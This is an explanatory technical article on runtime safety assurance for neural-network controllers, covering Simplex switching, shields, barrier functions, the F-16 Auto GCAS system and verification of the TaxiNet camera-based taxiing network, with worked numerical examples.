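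Lui Sha and colleagues introduced Simplex in the 1990s. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still centres its plan for learned controllers on Simplex switching. It stresses that the backup does not have to do the same job as the network. For example, a delivery robot's backup may only be able to stop the robot.

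### Safe now and safe later

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so a check of its present position finds no fault. But no driver could prevent the crash, so a useful check has to predict where the car is heading.

In Simplex, a *decision module* makes this check once every control period, often a tenth of a second or less. It reads the current state, such as position and speed, from the sensors. The network proposes an action. The module uses a model of the machine to predict the state that action would produce by the end of the period, and tests whether the backup could keep the machine safe from there. If so, the module sends the network's action to the motors; otherwise, it sends the backup's.

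Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state the test precisely. Write f(s, a) for the state that follows s after one period of action a, and β(s) for the backup's action in state s. The *recoverable set* R is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

f(s, β(s)) ∈ R for every s in R

Once the machine is in R, the backup can keep it there forever. The *switching condition* hands control to the backup whenever the network proposes an action a for which

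f(s, a) ∉ R

If the machine starts in R, it is still in R after each period, and so it remains safe. The module accepts the network's action only after checking that the next state is in R, and if it rejects the action, the backup keeps the machine in R. This holds for any network, so it is an interface-level guarantee. It depends on the sensors reporting the true state, f describing the real machine, and the module finishing its work before the period ends.

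Engineers can describe R in advance with a formula, or they can simulate the backup during operation to test whether a state is in R. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a formula is quick to evaluate, but is hard to find for complicated machines and often leaves out many recoverable states. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, though modelling errors grow with the length of the simulated run. The run must also end in a condition that is safe indefinitely. For a car this can be a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup may end in a repeated circle.

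### A vehicle and an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Every 0.1 s, its network chooses an acceleration of up to 2 m/s². Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the vehicle stops. A vehicle braking at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before stopping, a formula that also appears in safety rules for self-driving cars.

If the network commands maximum acceleration for one period, the vehicle covers 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.2²/10 = 10.40 m. The obstacle must therefore be at least 11.41 m away before the network's commands can go unrestricted. A module that checks each proposed command can allow a slightly shorter distance. If the command is to hold the current speed, 11 m is enough.

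If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the module still calculates with 5 m/s² and accepts the acceleration at 11.41 m. One period later, the backup takes over with 10.40 m left, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at √(10.2² − 2 × 4 × 10.40), or about 4.6 m/s. Missing one computer deadline has a similar effect, because the vehicle rolls on for another 0.1 s before it brakes.

| Actual braking | Delay before braking | Speed at the obstacle |
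|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | none | 0 |
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 3.2 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | none | 4.6 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 0.1 s | 5.4 m/s |

In the two wet-road cases, the decision module performs its calculation as designed. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², and the real vehicle no longer does.

The designer can assume 4 m/s² instead, and the network then needs 14.0 m. On a dry road, the module takes control from the network 2.6 m earlier than necessary. At 11.41 m from the obstacle, the network could accelerate freely only below about 9 m/s instead of 10. This resembles backing off from the peak in the forest model. The vehicle gives up about a tenth of its speed near obstacles and gains protection against wet roads, but not against ice.

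The check never stops a network that recognises rain from slowing down, so it does not itself make a wet road more dangerous. The danger grows only if the builders rely on the check and stop testing how the network drives on wet roads.

### Returning control to the network

In the original design, once the backup takes over, it stays in control until a person re-enables the other controller. If the backup can only stop the machine, the mission ends there. Neural Simplex, a variant by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the network and uses the interruption to retrain it. While the backup is in control, the network continues to propose actions, which the machine doesn't carry out. A simulator computes where each action would have led. The training algorithm penalises actions that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set and rewards those that would have served the task.

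If the module returned control to the network as soon as it was permissible, the two controllers could alternate every few periods. Requiring more distance to return control than to take it away prevents this. Phan and colleagues simulated a rover with 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that decelerate it at 1.6 m/s². At full speed it needs 0.2 m to stop. They add 0.2 m of clearance, and 0.01 m for obstacles that stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. The network therefore loses control at full speed if its next action would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 m. It regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

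The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the backup had to take over in 456 of the runs. The rover drove for 70,974 control periods in total, and each period provided a training update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 random positions. Before retraining, it had proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached its target in 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller in other environments. The network still needs its backup because it sometimes proposed unrecoverable actions even after retraining.

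The second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for a patient with diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered, so the most the backup can do is switch off the pump. The module therefore has to act early, accepting a dose only if the patient's blood glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off from then on. Phan and colleagues deliberately gave the network too little initial training. It triggered the switch to the backup in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. These results depend on a linear model of the patient, so they may not hold for a person who absorbs insulin differently than the model assumes.

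### Backups that nobody has proved safe

Engineers have no general method for building a provably safe backup when a machine's motion is non-linear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks safety during operation instead of proving the backup safe in advance. In each period the main controller proposes one command, and a second controller, which may also be a neural network, extends it into a complete plan. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever. Otherwise the module continues with the most recent plan it accepted.

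The module always keeps a plan that it has already checked, so the machine stays safe even if both controllers are wrong or a check takes too long. The module needs one safe plan to start, such as every aircraft flying in its own circle. The safety guarantee also depends heavily on the module's model of the machine. Mehmood and colleagues consider this acceptable because conventional control theory requires an accurate model too.

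In one simulation, 12 robots started around a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units from the others. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units. With seven robots and uncertain sensor readings, the module had to compute all the positions each robot might reach, which took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

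The other simulation used F-16 fighter aircraft that flew towards each other across a circle. The second controller consisted of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. When three aircraft flew under the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to require 1,500 feet, kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

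A margin of half a foot is enough in a simulator, where the decision module can predict each aircraft's path almost exactly. In real flight, the 1,000 feet between the required separation and a near collision would have to protect against wind and faulty measurements.

Simulation speed is another obstacle. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. One processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, while the aircraft start almost a minute from the centre of the circle. Without faster code or more processors, the module would often fall back on its stored plan, and the aircraft would be safe but make little progress towards their destinations.

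### Separate domains on one chip

A proof about the decision module is of little use if a fault in the network's software can crash the computer that runs both. Neural networks usually run under a general operating system such as Linux, which has unpredictable delays, and rely on large software libraries that attackers can exploit. In *Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore divide a single chip into two domains. The network runs in one, and the decision module and backup run in the other, which is the only domain that can command the motors. A *hypervisor*, a small layer of software beneath the operating systems, controls which processors, memory and devices each domain can use. Because the separation depends on the hypervisor, it becomes part of the trusted base.

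The first test used a real pendulum that a motor keeps upright by turning a horizontal arm. The module uses the angles of the arm and pendulum, and their rates of change, to calculate an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when the index falls to 0.1. When an experimenter pushed the pendulum hard, it began to lose balance under the network's control. The backup restored its balance, and the network resumed control.

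The exchange between the domains, including the network's calculation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, against a period of 4 milliseconds. With so little time to spare, Nesti and colleagues checked only the current state and did not predict the next one. They reasoned that the region they used was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they never saw the pendulum leave the true region in their tests. This is reasonable engineering, but it replaces a step of the proof with experience, because a bad command could in principle carry the pendulum from inside the smaller region to beyond recovery within one period.

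In the second test, a rover drove along a corridor and measured distances with a laser scanner ten times a second. As the rover approached an object, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person restarted it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The backup slowed the rover in the bends, and it completed the course without stopping.

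The corridor was only about two metres wide, and large safety zones at the sides would have caused many unnecessary stops, so Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller. They justified this partly by noting that the network's final layer cannot request more than 1 m/s. The design was meant to need no assumptions about the learned component, but this was one, and the simulated attack violated it. The rover did not hit a wall in the run they describe, but they had tested only the forward zones at the full speed of 3 m/s.

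### Shields

In *reinforcement learning*, a network learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, so ordinary training includes dangerous trials. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues use a model of the system to calculate which actions are unsafe in each state. The resulting *shield* blocks or corrects those actions during and after training.

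A small constructed example shows the calculation. A cart moves along a track towards a wall at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the network may raise the speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged. The cart then moves the number of cells given by its speed, and it crashes if there are fewer free cells ahead than that.

The calculation works backwards from the crash. It first marks every state in which every available action crashes the cart at once. These are speed 2 with no free cells, and speed 3 with none or one. It then marks any state in which every action leads to a crash or to a marked state. This adds speed 3 with two free cells, because keeping the speed crashes the cart, and slowing down leaves it at speed 2 with no free cells. Another round adds nothing, so the calculation ends. The shield permits every action that avoids both crashes and marked states.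 For example, at speed 2 with three free cells, the cart may keep its speed or slow down, but not speed up.

The unmarked states are those from which some sequence of actions is safe forever. They include the recoverable set of every possible backup, so a shield lets the network take any action that is safe according to the model. The drawback is the size of the table. Phan and colleagues note that the method needs a finite number of states and actions, so engineers must divide continuous measurements into steps. The seven robots in the simulation by Mehmood and colleagues have 28 measurements between them. With ten steps for each, the table would need 10^28 entries.

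Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the table by using a short program as the network's backup. They first train the network, then search for a program that imitates it, together with a proof that the program keeps the system inside a safe set.

### Barrier functions

A switch to full braking is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues warn that passengers may dislike it and that frequent switching can wear out the machinery. *Control barrier functions* allow a gradual correction. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Every action must then satisfy

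dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the set. Of all the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the network's proposal. The guarantee requires that at least one available action satisfies the inequality in every state of the set, and finding a function h with this property is the hard part.

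For the vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s², a suitable h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/10. With α(h) = h, a vehicle at 10 m/s may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when it is 24 m away and may hold its speed at 20 m. At 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake fully. The ride is smoother than with a switch, but the filter starts to intervene at more than twice the distance. A steeper α delays the intervention but makes the braking more sudden. With α(h) = 10h, the filter begins to limit the network only at 11.4 m, and the braking is almost as sudden as with a switch.

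*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a related function to decide when to switch. In experiments on a detailed model of a small power grid, the backup took over only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, and the grid stayed within its limits even when an attacker altered the network's inputs.

### Networks trained behind a safety layer

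Frank's paradox of robustness suggests that a network trained behind such a layer might never learn to be safe by itself. Phan and colleagues measured this on a simulated inverted pendulum. They used two standard learning algorithms and trained each network for a million steps. In one version, the backup replaced every unrecoverable action, and the algorithm learned from the backup's action instead of the network's. In the other, the algorithm learned from the network's bad action, with a large penalty, and the backup then ended the run safely.

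Afterwards, each network ran without a backup from the same 1,000 starting states, and each run ended at the first unrecoverable action. The networks that learned from the backup's actions failed in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average. The networks that learned from penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Replacing bad actions with random recoverable ones instead of the backup's also produced networks that failed every time.

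A safety layer protected the pendulum in both versions of the training, so protection alone did not make the networks dependent on it. The difference was whether the training data included the networks' own mistakes. Results from the rover and the artificial pancreas support this reading. Both networks trained beside a backup, were penalized for each bad proposal, and became safer when run without the backup. Phan and colleagues advise against training a network to copy its backup, because the network might then lose the performance that justified using it.

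The evidence is limited because the pendulum is a simple task, Phan and colleagues were comparing their own method with alternatives, and they report one training run for each combination of algorithm and method. A thousand tests of one network show how that network behaves, but not how often the same training would produce a similar one. Engineers can still easily act on the result by counting every intervention as a failure during training and by testing the network in simulation with the safety layer off.

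### Ground collisions in the F-16

The same architecture works when the unverified controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

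An engineer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the system builds a profile of the highest ground ahead and constantly calculates the path a recovery would take. If that path would meet the profile, the system starts the recovery. This is the Simplex test, with a single predefined manoeuvre as the backup. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify than an optimised path, and pilots trust it more because it resembles what they would do themselves.

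Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical trials, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95 per cent confidence. The target in commercial aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Tests alone could never demonstrate a rate that low, so the manoeuvre and the switching logic have to be simple enough for engineers to analyse. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system, and it had saved four pilots. Popular Science later reported that it had saved 11 pilots and 10 F-16s, citing a spokesperson for the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system.

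Auto GCAS protects only against collisions with the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths to such collisions, and lists mid-air collisions as the second-largest category of accidents. Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a stored terrain map, so it cannot avoid a mast that is missing from the map. It must also stay inactive during landing, during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the air, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. An automatic recovery usually prevents harm outside these situations, but a sudden pull-up next to a tanker aircraft could cause an accident.

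False alarms were a central concern for the system's designers. Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements in order of priority as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Putting non-interference ahead of collision prevention makes sense because the system can only protect pilots who leave it on. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from these flights that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also select a mode for low flying that has smaller margins but gives less protection.

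The Black-Box Simplex simulations show the same drawback in another form. In the four-aircraft case, the ACAS Xu networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly straighter routes and pass at 1,600 feet. Both met the safety requirement of 1,500 feet, so the networks made the aircraft take unnecessary detours. Mehmood and colleagues point out that even a decision module that rejects every new plan is perfectly safe. The safety guarantee does not depend on how often the module intervenes, so engineers have to measure that separately.

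Several safety layers on one aircraft can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a research design with separate monitors for the ground and for a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. If both dangers are imminent, the aircraft avoids the ground, even if that means crossing the geofence. Each monitor is easy to verify alone, but the rule that ranks them must also be verified. A combined system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it would need far more resources.

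The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have replaced the human pilot with a learned controller on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the controller off. A safety pilot can notice dangers that a monitor wasn't programmed to detect, but no one can prove that the pilot will react in time. A hard turn can also leave a pilot unconscious, as happened to the student over Arizona.

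## A camera network that guides a taxiing aircraft

To hand control to a backup in time, a decision module needs the machine's correct position. The rover and the pendulum had sensors that measured it. An aircraft that steers by camera gets its position from a neural network, and when that estimate is wrong, the controller and any monitor that uses the same estimate both act on the wrong position.

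Researchers have studied camera-guided taxiing mainly on TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed to keep aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes a 24-layer version that takes a colour photograph of 360 by 200 pixels and outputs the aircraft's sideways offset in metres and heading in degrees, both relative to the centreline. A conventional controller turns these two numbers into steering commands, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the centreline or point more than 35 degrees away from it. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was a stricter limit of 1.5 m from the centreline at all times.

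### Why a clamp does not help

TaxiNet's interface is narrow because the network reduces the 216,000 numbers in each photograph to two, and only those two reach the controller. The network's outputs are scaled so that they always lie within the safe range of 8 m and 35 degrees, but this does not keep the aircraft on the taxiway. If the aircraft is 7 m to the left and the network outputs an offset of 0, the output is within the range, but the controller has no offset to correct.

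The effect of a constant error is easy to calculate. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use this control law, with the offset in metres and the angles in degrees:

steering angle = −0.74 × estimated offset − 0.44 × estimated heading

The aircraft settles on a straight course where the steering angle is zero. If the network always estimates that the aircraft is 3 m further right than it is, the aircraft settles 3 m to the left of the centreline. If the network's offset estimate is correct but its heading estimate is always wrong by 10 degrees, the aircraft settles 0.44 × 10 / 0.74, or 5.9 m, to one side. The guarantee that the aircraft stays on the taxiway therefore depends on the network's accuracy.

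### Dividing the proof

*Assume-guarantee verification* separates the parts of a system that engineers can model from those they cannot. For TaxiNet, the controller and the motion of the aircraft are on one side, and the camera and network on the other. The proof has two steps:

1. If the estimates always meet a condition A, the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.
2. The camera and network always meet A.

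A is what the controller's contract assumes and what the network's contract has to guarantee.

A rough calculation gives one possible A. Suppose the offset estimate is never wrong by more than E metres and the heading estimate never by more than D degrees. Katz and colleagues model an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. For small angles and frequent steering corrections, their equations keep an aircraft that starts on the centreline within about

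E + 0.6 × D metres

of it, even if the errors vary in the most harmful way. Errors of up to 3 m and 10 degrees keep it within about 9 m, which is enough on their runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centre. Boeing's 1.5 m requires much smaller errors, such as 0.8 m and 1 degree.

The second step is harder than the first, which is ordinary control engineering. On 11,108 images from Boeing, the network that Păsăreanu and colleagues studied was wrong by 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees on average. Both averages are below 3 m and 10 degrees, but individual errors can be much larger. When they divided the offset into five bands, each 3.2 m wide, the network chose the correct band for 84 per cent of the images taken from the centre, but for only 25 per cent of those from the far left and 36 per cent of those from the far right. It placed 152 of the 398 far-left images in the centre band, for which the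 controller would not steer the aircraft back to the centre.

Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which mainly used runs along the centreline. Like the forest model, the network does best where its designers expected the aircraft to be and worst near the edge, where a mistake matters most. To show that training mostly along the centreline caused the weakness, someone would have to train a second network on evenly spread positions and compare the two.

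### The weakest assumption that is enough

A limit on the size of the errors is stricter than necessary, because an estimate can be far off and still lead to the right steering command. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues therefore compute the *weakest assumption*, a condition that a network meets exactly when the modelled aircraft is safe with that network (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

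The smallest model has three positions (left, centre, right), three headings (left, straight, right) and three commands (turn left, turn right, go straight). The algorithm first finds every way the aircraft can leave the taxiway or turn too far. It then works backwards, as the shield calculation for the cart did, and rules out each estimate that would make such an outcome unavoidable. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right". All three make the controller turn left. A developer can test the network against this list, which permits harmless errors. The project's industrial partner uses such lists to help draw up requirements for the network.

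The algorithm doesn't need images or access to the network. With three positions, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a version of the assumption that uses only the estimates, because the true position is not available during operation, and this version can serve as a runtime monitor. In the smallest model, the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the next one must make it turn left, or the monitor aborts the run. A separate check of the model confirmed that an aircraft with this monitor never violates either safety limit, however wrong the network's estimates are.

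The guarantee is strong because the model is simple. The monitor's seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can safely reach. The model has a known starting point and no wind, so the commands alone determine where the aircraft is, and the monitor in effect tracks the position without the camera. A network that always reported "centre, pointing straight" would never fail this monitor. That is harmless in the model, where nothing pushes the aircraft off its line, but in a real crosswind the aircraft would drift off the taxiway and the monitor would not react.

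The monitor also interrupts many runs that could have continued. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates measured on the Boeing images to calculate the probability that the monitor aborts a run. This probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

Sayan Mitra's research group calls conditions of this kind *perception contracts* and has applied them to automatic landing and to vehicles that keep formation by camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe one of the group's methods (Hsieh, Mitra and others, 2022) as using data to find a description of the network that is strict enough for the system to be safe, then measuring how closely the real network matches it. Fitting the contract to data makes it more likely that a real network can meet it, but the result is a measured rate of agreement, not a proof. In *Scenario-based Compositional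 Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) note that contracts also do not show how likely an accident is if the network breaks them.

### How verifiers examine a network

Engineers would prefer to prove the second step. A *neural-network verifier* takes a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set.

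A network with two nodes is enough to show how this works. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and its output is y = a + b, where

a = max(0, x − 0.5) and b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6. The quickest method passes ranges through the network. Both a and b lie between 0 and 0.5, so this method shows only that y lies between 0 and 1. The bound is too loose because the method ignores the fact that a and b cannot both be large. A more careful method considers two cases. If x is at most 0.5, then a is 0 and y is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, then b is 0 and y is again at most 0.5, so y never exceeds 0.6.

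The range method is *sound* (it never proves anything false) but not *complete* (it can fail to prove something true). Splitting every node into its two cases gives a complete method, but a network with 300 nodes has up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. Practical complete verifiers rule out most combinations without examining them one by one. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) note in *Vehicle* that the faster, incomplete verifiers also cannot handle conditions that relate an output to an input, such as "the steering must roughly cancel the offset", and that many control problems need such conditions.

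Reluplex, published in 2017, was one of the first verifiers to prove useful properties of networks built for a real task. It was applied to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from which the networks in the F-16 simulations were derived. These networks take a few measurements, such as the aircraft's own speed and the distance and angle to an intruder, and score five possible actions. Because the inputs are few and each has a physical meaning, an engineer can state a property directly, such as how the network must respond when the intruder is far away. Each property concerns a single output, so the proofs do not rule out a collision like the one in the simulation with 15 aircraft, which resulted from a long series of outputs across many aircraft.

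The size of network that verifiers can handle has since grown quickly. In 2022, Daggitt and colleagues put the limit at tens or even hundreds of thousands of nodes, with some proofs taking hours or days. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) put it at up to millions. Most of this research concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the answer much. The property that TaxiNet needs covers every image the camera could take from a given position. Nobody knows how to define that set as a list of conditions on pixels, and making verifiers faster does not solve that problem.

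### A network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues supplied a definition by training a second network to imitate the camera. They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which a discriminator learns to distinguish real images from those a generator produces, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Their generator takes the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that account for differences such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of runway.

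Katz and colleagues then connected the generator to the network that estimates position. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so a verifier can examine it as if it were an ACAS Xu network. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they had to simplify the system to do this, reducing each colour image to 8 by 16 grey pixels and replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

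The verifier divides all combinations of offset and heading into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, it calculates the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could produce, then uses the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. Working backwards from the runway's edge, it marks each cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. The aircraft stays on the runway from any unmarked cell, and may also do so from a marked one, because the calculated ranges are wider than necessary. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards. From any starting point on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

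This proof covers a whole run of any length and requires no assumption about how often the network errs, but it applies only to images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues tested that limit by calculating the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. They found that one candidate generator mostly drew the gaps between centreline dashes. With the better generator, the worst match differed from its training image by a slight shift in the angle of the line at the runway's edge.

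However, the test compares the generator with its training images, which all come from one stretch of one simulated runway. It therefore cannot show whether the generator covers rain or dusk, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs after finding that extreme values often produced images with visible flaws. This was sensible, since their measure of coverage hardly changed, but it means the set of images behind the proof depends partly on their judgement.

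Later work has moved on to harder tasks. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests its models of the camera on both taxiing and emergency braking, but runs verification only on braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open. Researchers may therefore consider the taxiing benchmark solved, but solving it does not show how the network performs on real photographs.

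### From metres to network inputs

The two steps of the proof also use different units. A proof about a vehicle uses metres and degrees, while a verifier works with the network's inputs and outputs, which developers usually rescale to a range such as 0 to 1. Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two.

Their example is a car on a straight road that extends 3 m to either side of its centre. A crosswind changes by at most 1 m per time step from one step to the next, and a sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25 m. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The car stays on the road if the network satisfies

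|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 m of the centre.

If the car is now at p and was at q one step ago, it has just moved p − q. With a steady wind and the network's correction c, it will next be at 2p − q + c. Using the readings instead of the true positions changes this by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m, so the network's condition keeps that position within 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 m of the centre. The wind can add 1 m, so the car stays within 3 m, and the same argument applies to the next step.

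By the same calculation, if the sensor's error can reach E metres, the network's allowance falls from 1.25 to 2 − 3E. An error of 0.5 m reduces the allowance to 0.5, and an error of two thirds of a metre reduces it to zero, so this proof then fails for every network.

Before a reading reaches the network, ordinary code converts it from metres with (x + 4)/8, which turns the range from −4 to 4 m into 0 to 1. Suppose a programmer later changes the conversion to (x + 5)/10 to allow for a wider road, but doesn't change the network. A car 3 m to the right then produces the input 0.8, which the network was trained to treat as 2.4 m. The proofs about the car and the network are each still correct, but together they no longer describe the software running in the car.

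Daggitt and colleagues built a tool, Vehicle, that makes such mistakes harder to make. The engineer writes the condition once, in metres, together with the conversion. Vehicle translates it into a training goal, a query for the verifier, and a statement for use in the proof about the car, which is checked by a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The 2022 version also stores a fingerprint of the network's file, so that nobody can unknowingly apply a proof about one network to a retrained one. Using Vehicle, Daggitt and colleagues proved that a car steered by a network of more than 20,000 nodes never leaves the road. Earlier proofs of this kind inside a proof assistant covered networks of 10 or 20 nodes. They admit that the task is easy and that the network is far larger than it needs to be.

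The tool closes the gap when someone can write the conversion as a formula. There is no such formula for a camera, because the conversion from metres to pixels depends on paint, shadows, weather and the lens. Katz and colleagues trained a generator to replace the formula, so their proof applies to the real camera only to the extent that the generator imitates it accurately.

### From one image to a whole run

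Where a proof is out of reach, engineers can measure error rates instead, but a low error rate per image does not guarantee a safe run. Suppose the network fails on one image in 1,000, and that failures are independent. The chance that 1,000 images in a row contain no failure is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so nearly two runs in three contain at least one. At ten images a second, such a run lasts 100 seconds. For 99.9 per cent of runs to be free of failures, the network could fail on only about one image in a million. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million independent test images without a single failure.

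Real errors are not independent, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. If failures came in blocks of 50 images, each caused by one long shadow, with one block in every 50,000 images, the average would still be one in 1,000, but now about 98 per cent of the runs would contain no failure. In the remaining runs, the controller may steer by false estimates for five seconds, during which an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 25 m. If it points 10 degrees away from the centreline for that time, it moves more than 4 m sideways, whereas a single false estimate would hardly move it. The average per image does not show whether failures are isolated or clustered.

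Bensalem and colleagues relate a network's error rate in use to the probability that a system fails on a random demand, a measure from an industrial safety standard. For TaxiNet, this probability depends heavily on what counts as a demand. A run is the more useful unit because passengers are exposed to runs.

In their closed-loop analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues use the network's errors on single images to calculate the risk that a run ends off the taxiway. They start from a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight, the network classed 4,748 as straight (a probability of 0.675), 2,139 as pointing left (0.304) and 148 as pointing right (0.021). In the analysis, a table of these probabilities replaces the camera and the network, however large the network is. A program called a *probabilistic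 model checker* then combines the table with the controller and the aircraft's motion, and adds up the probabilities of all runs that end off the taxiway. This calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

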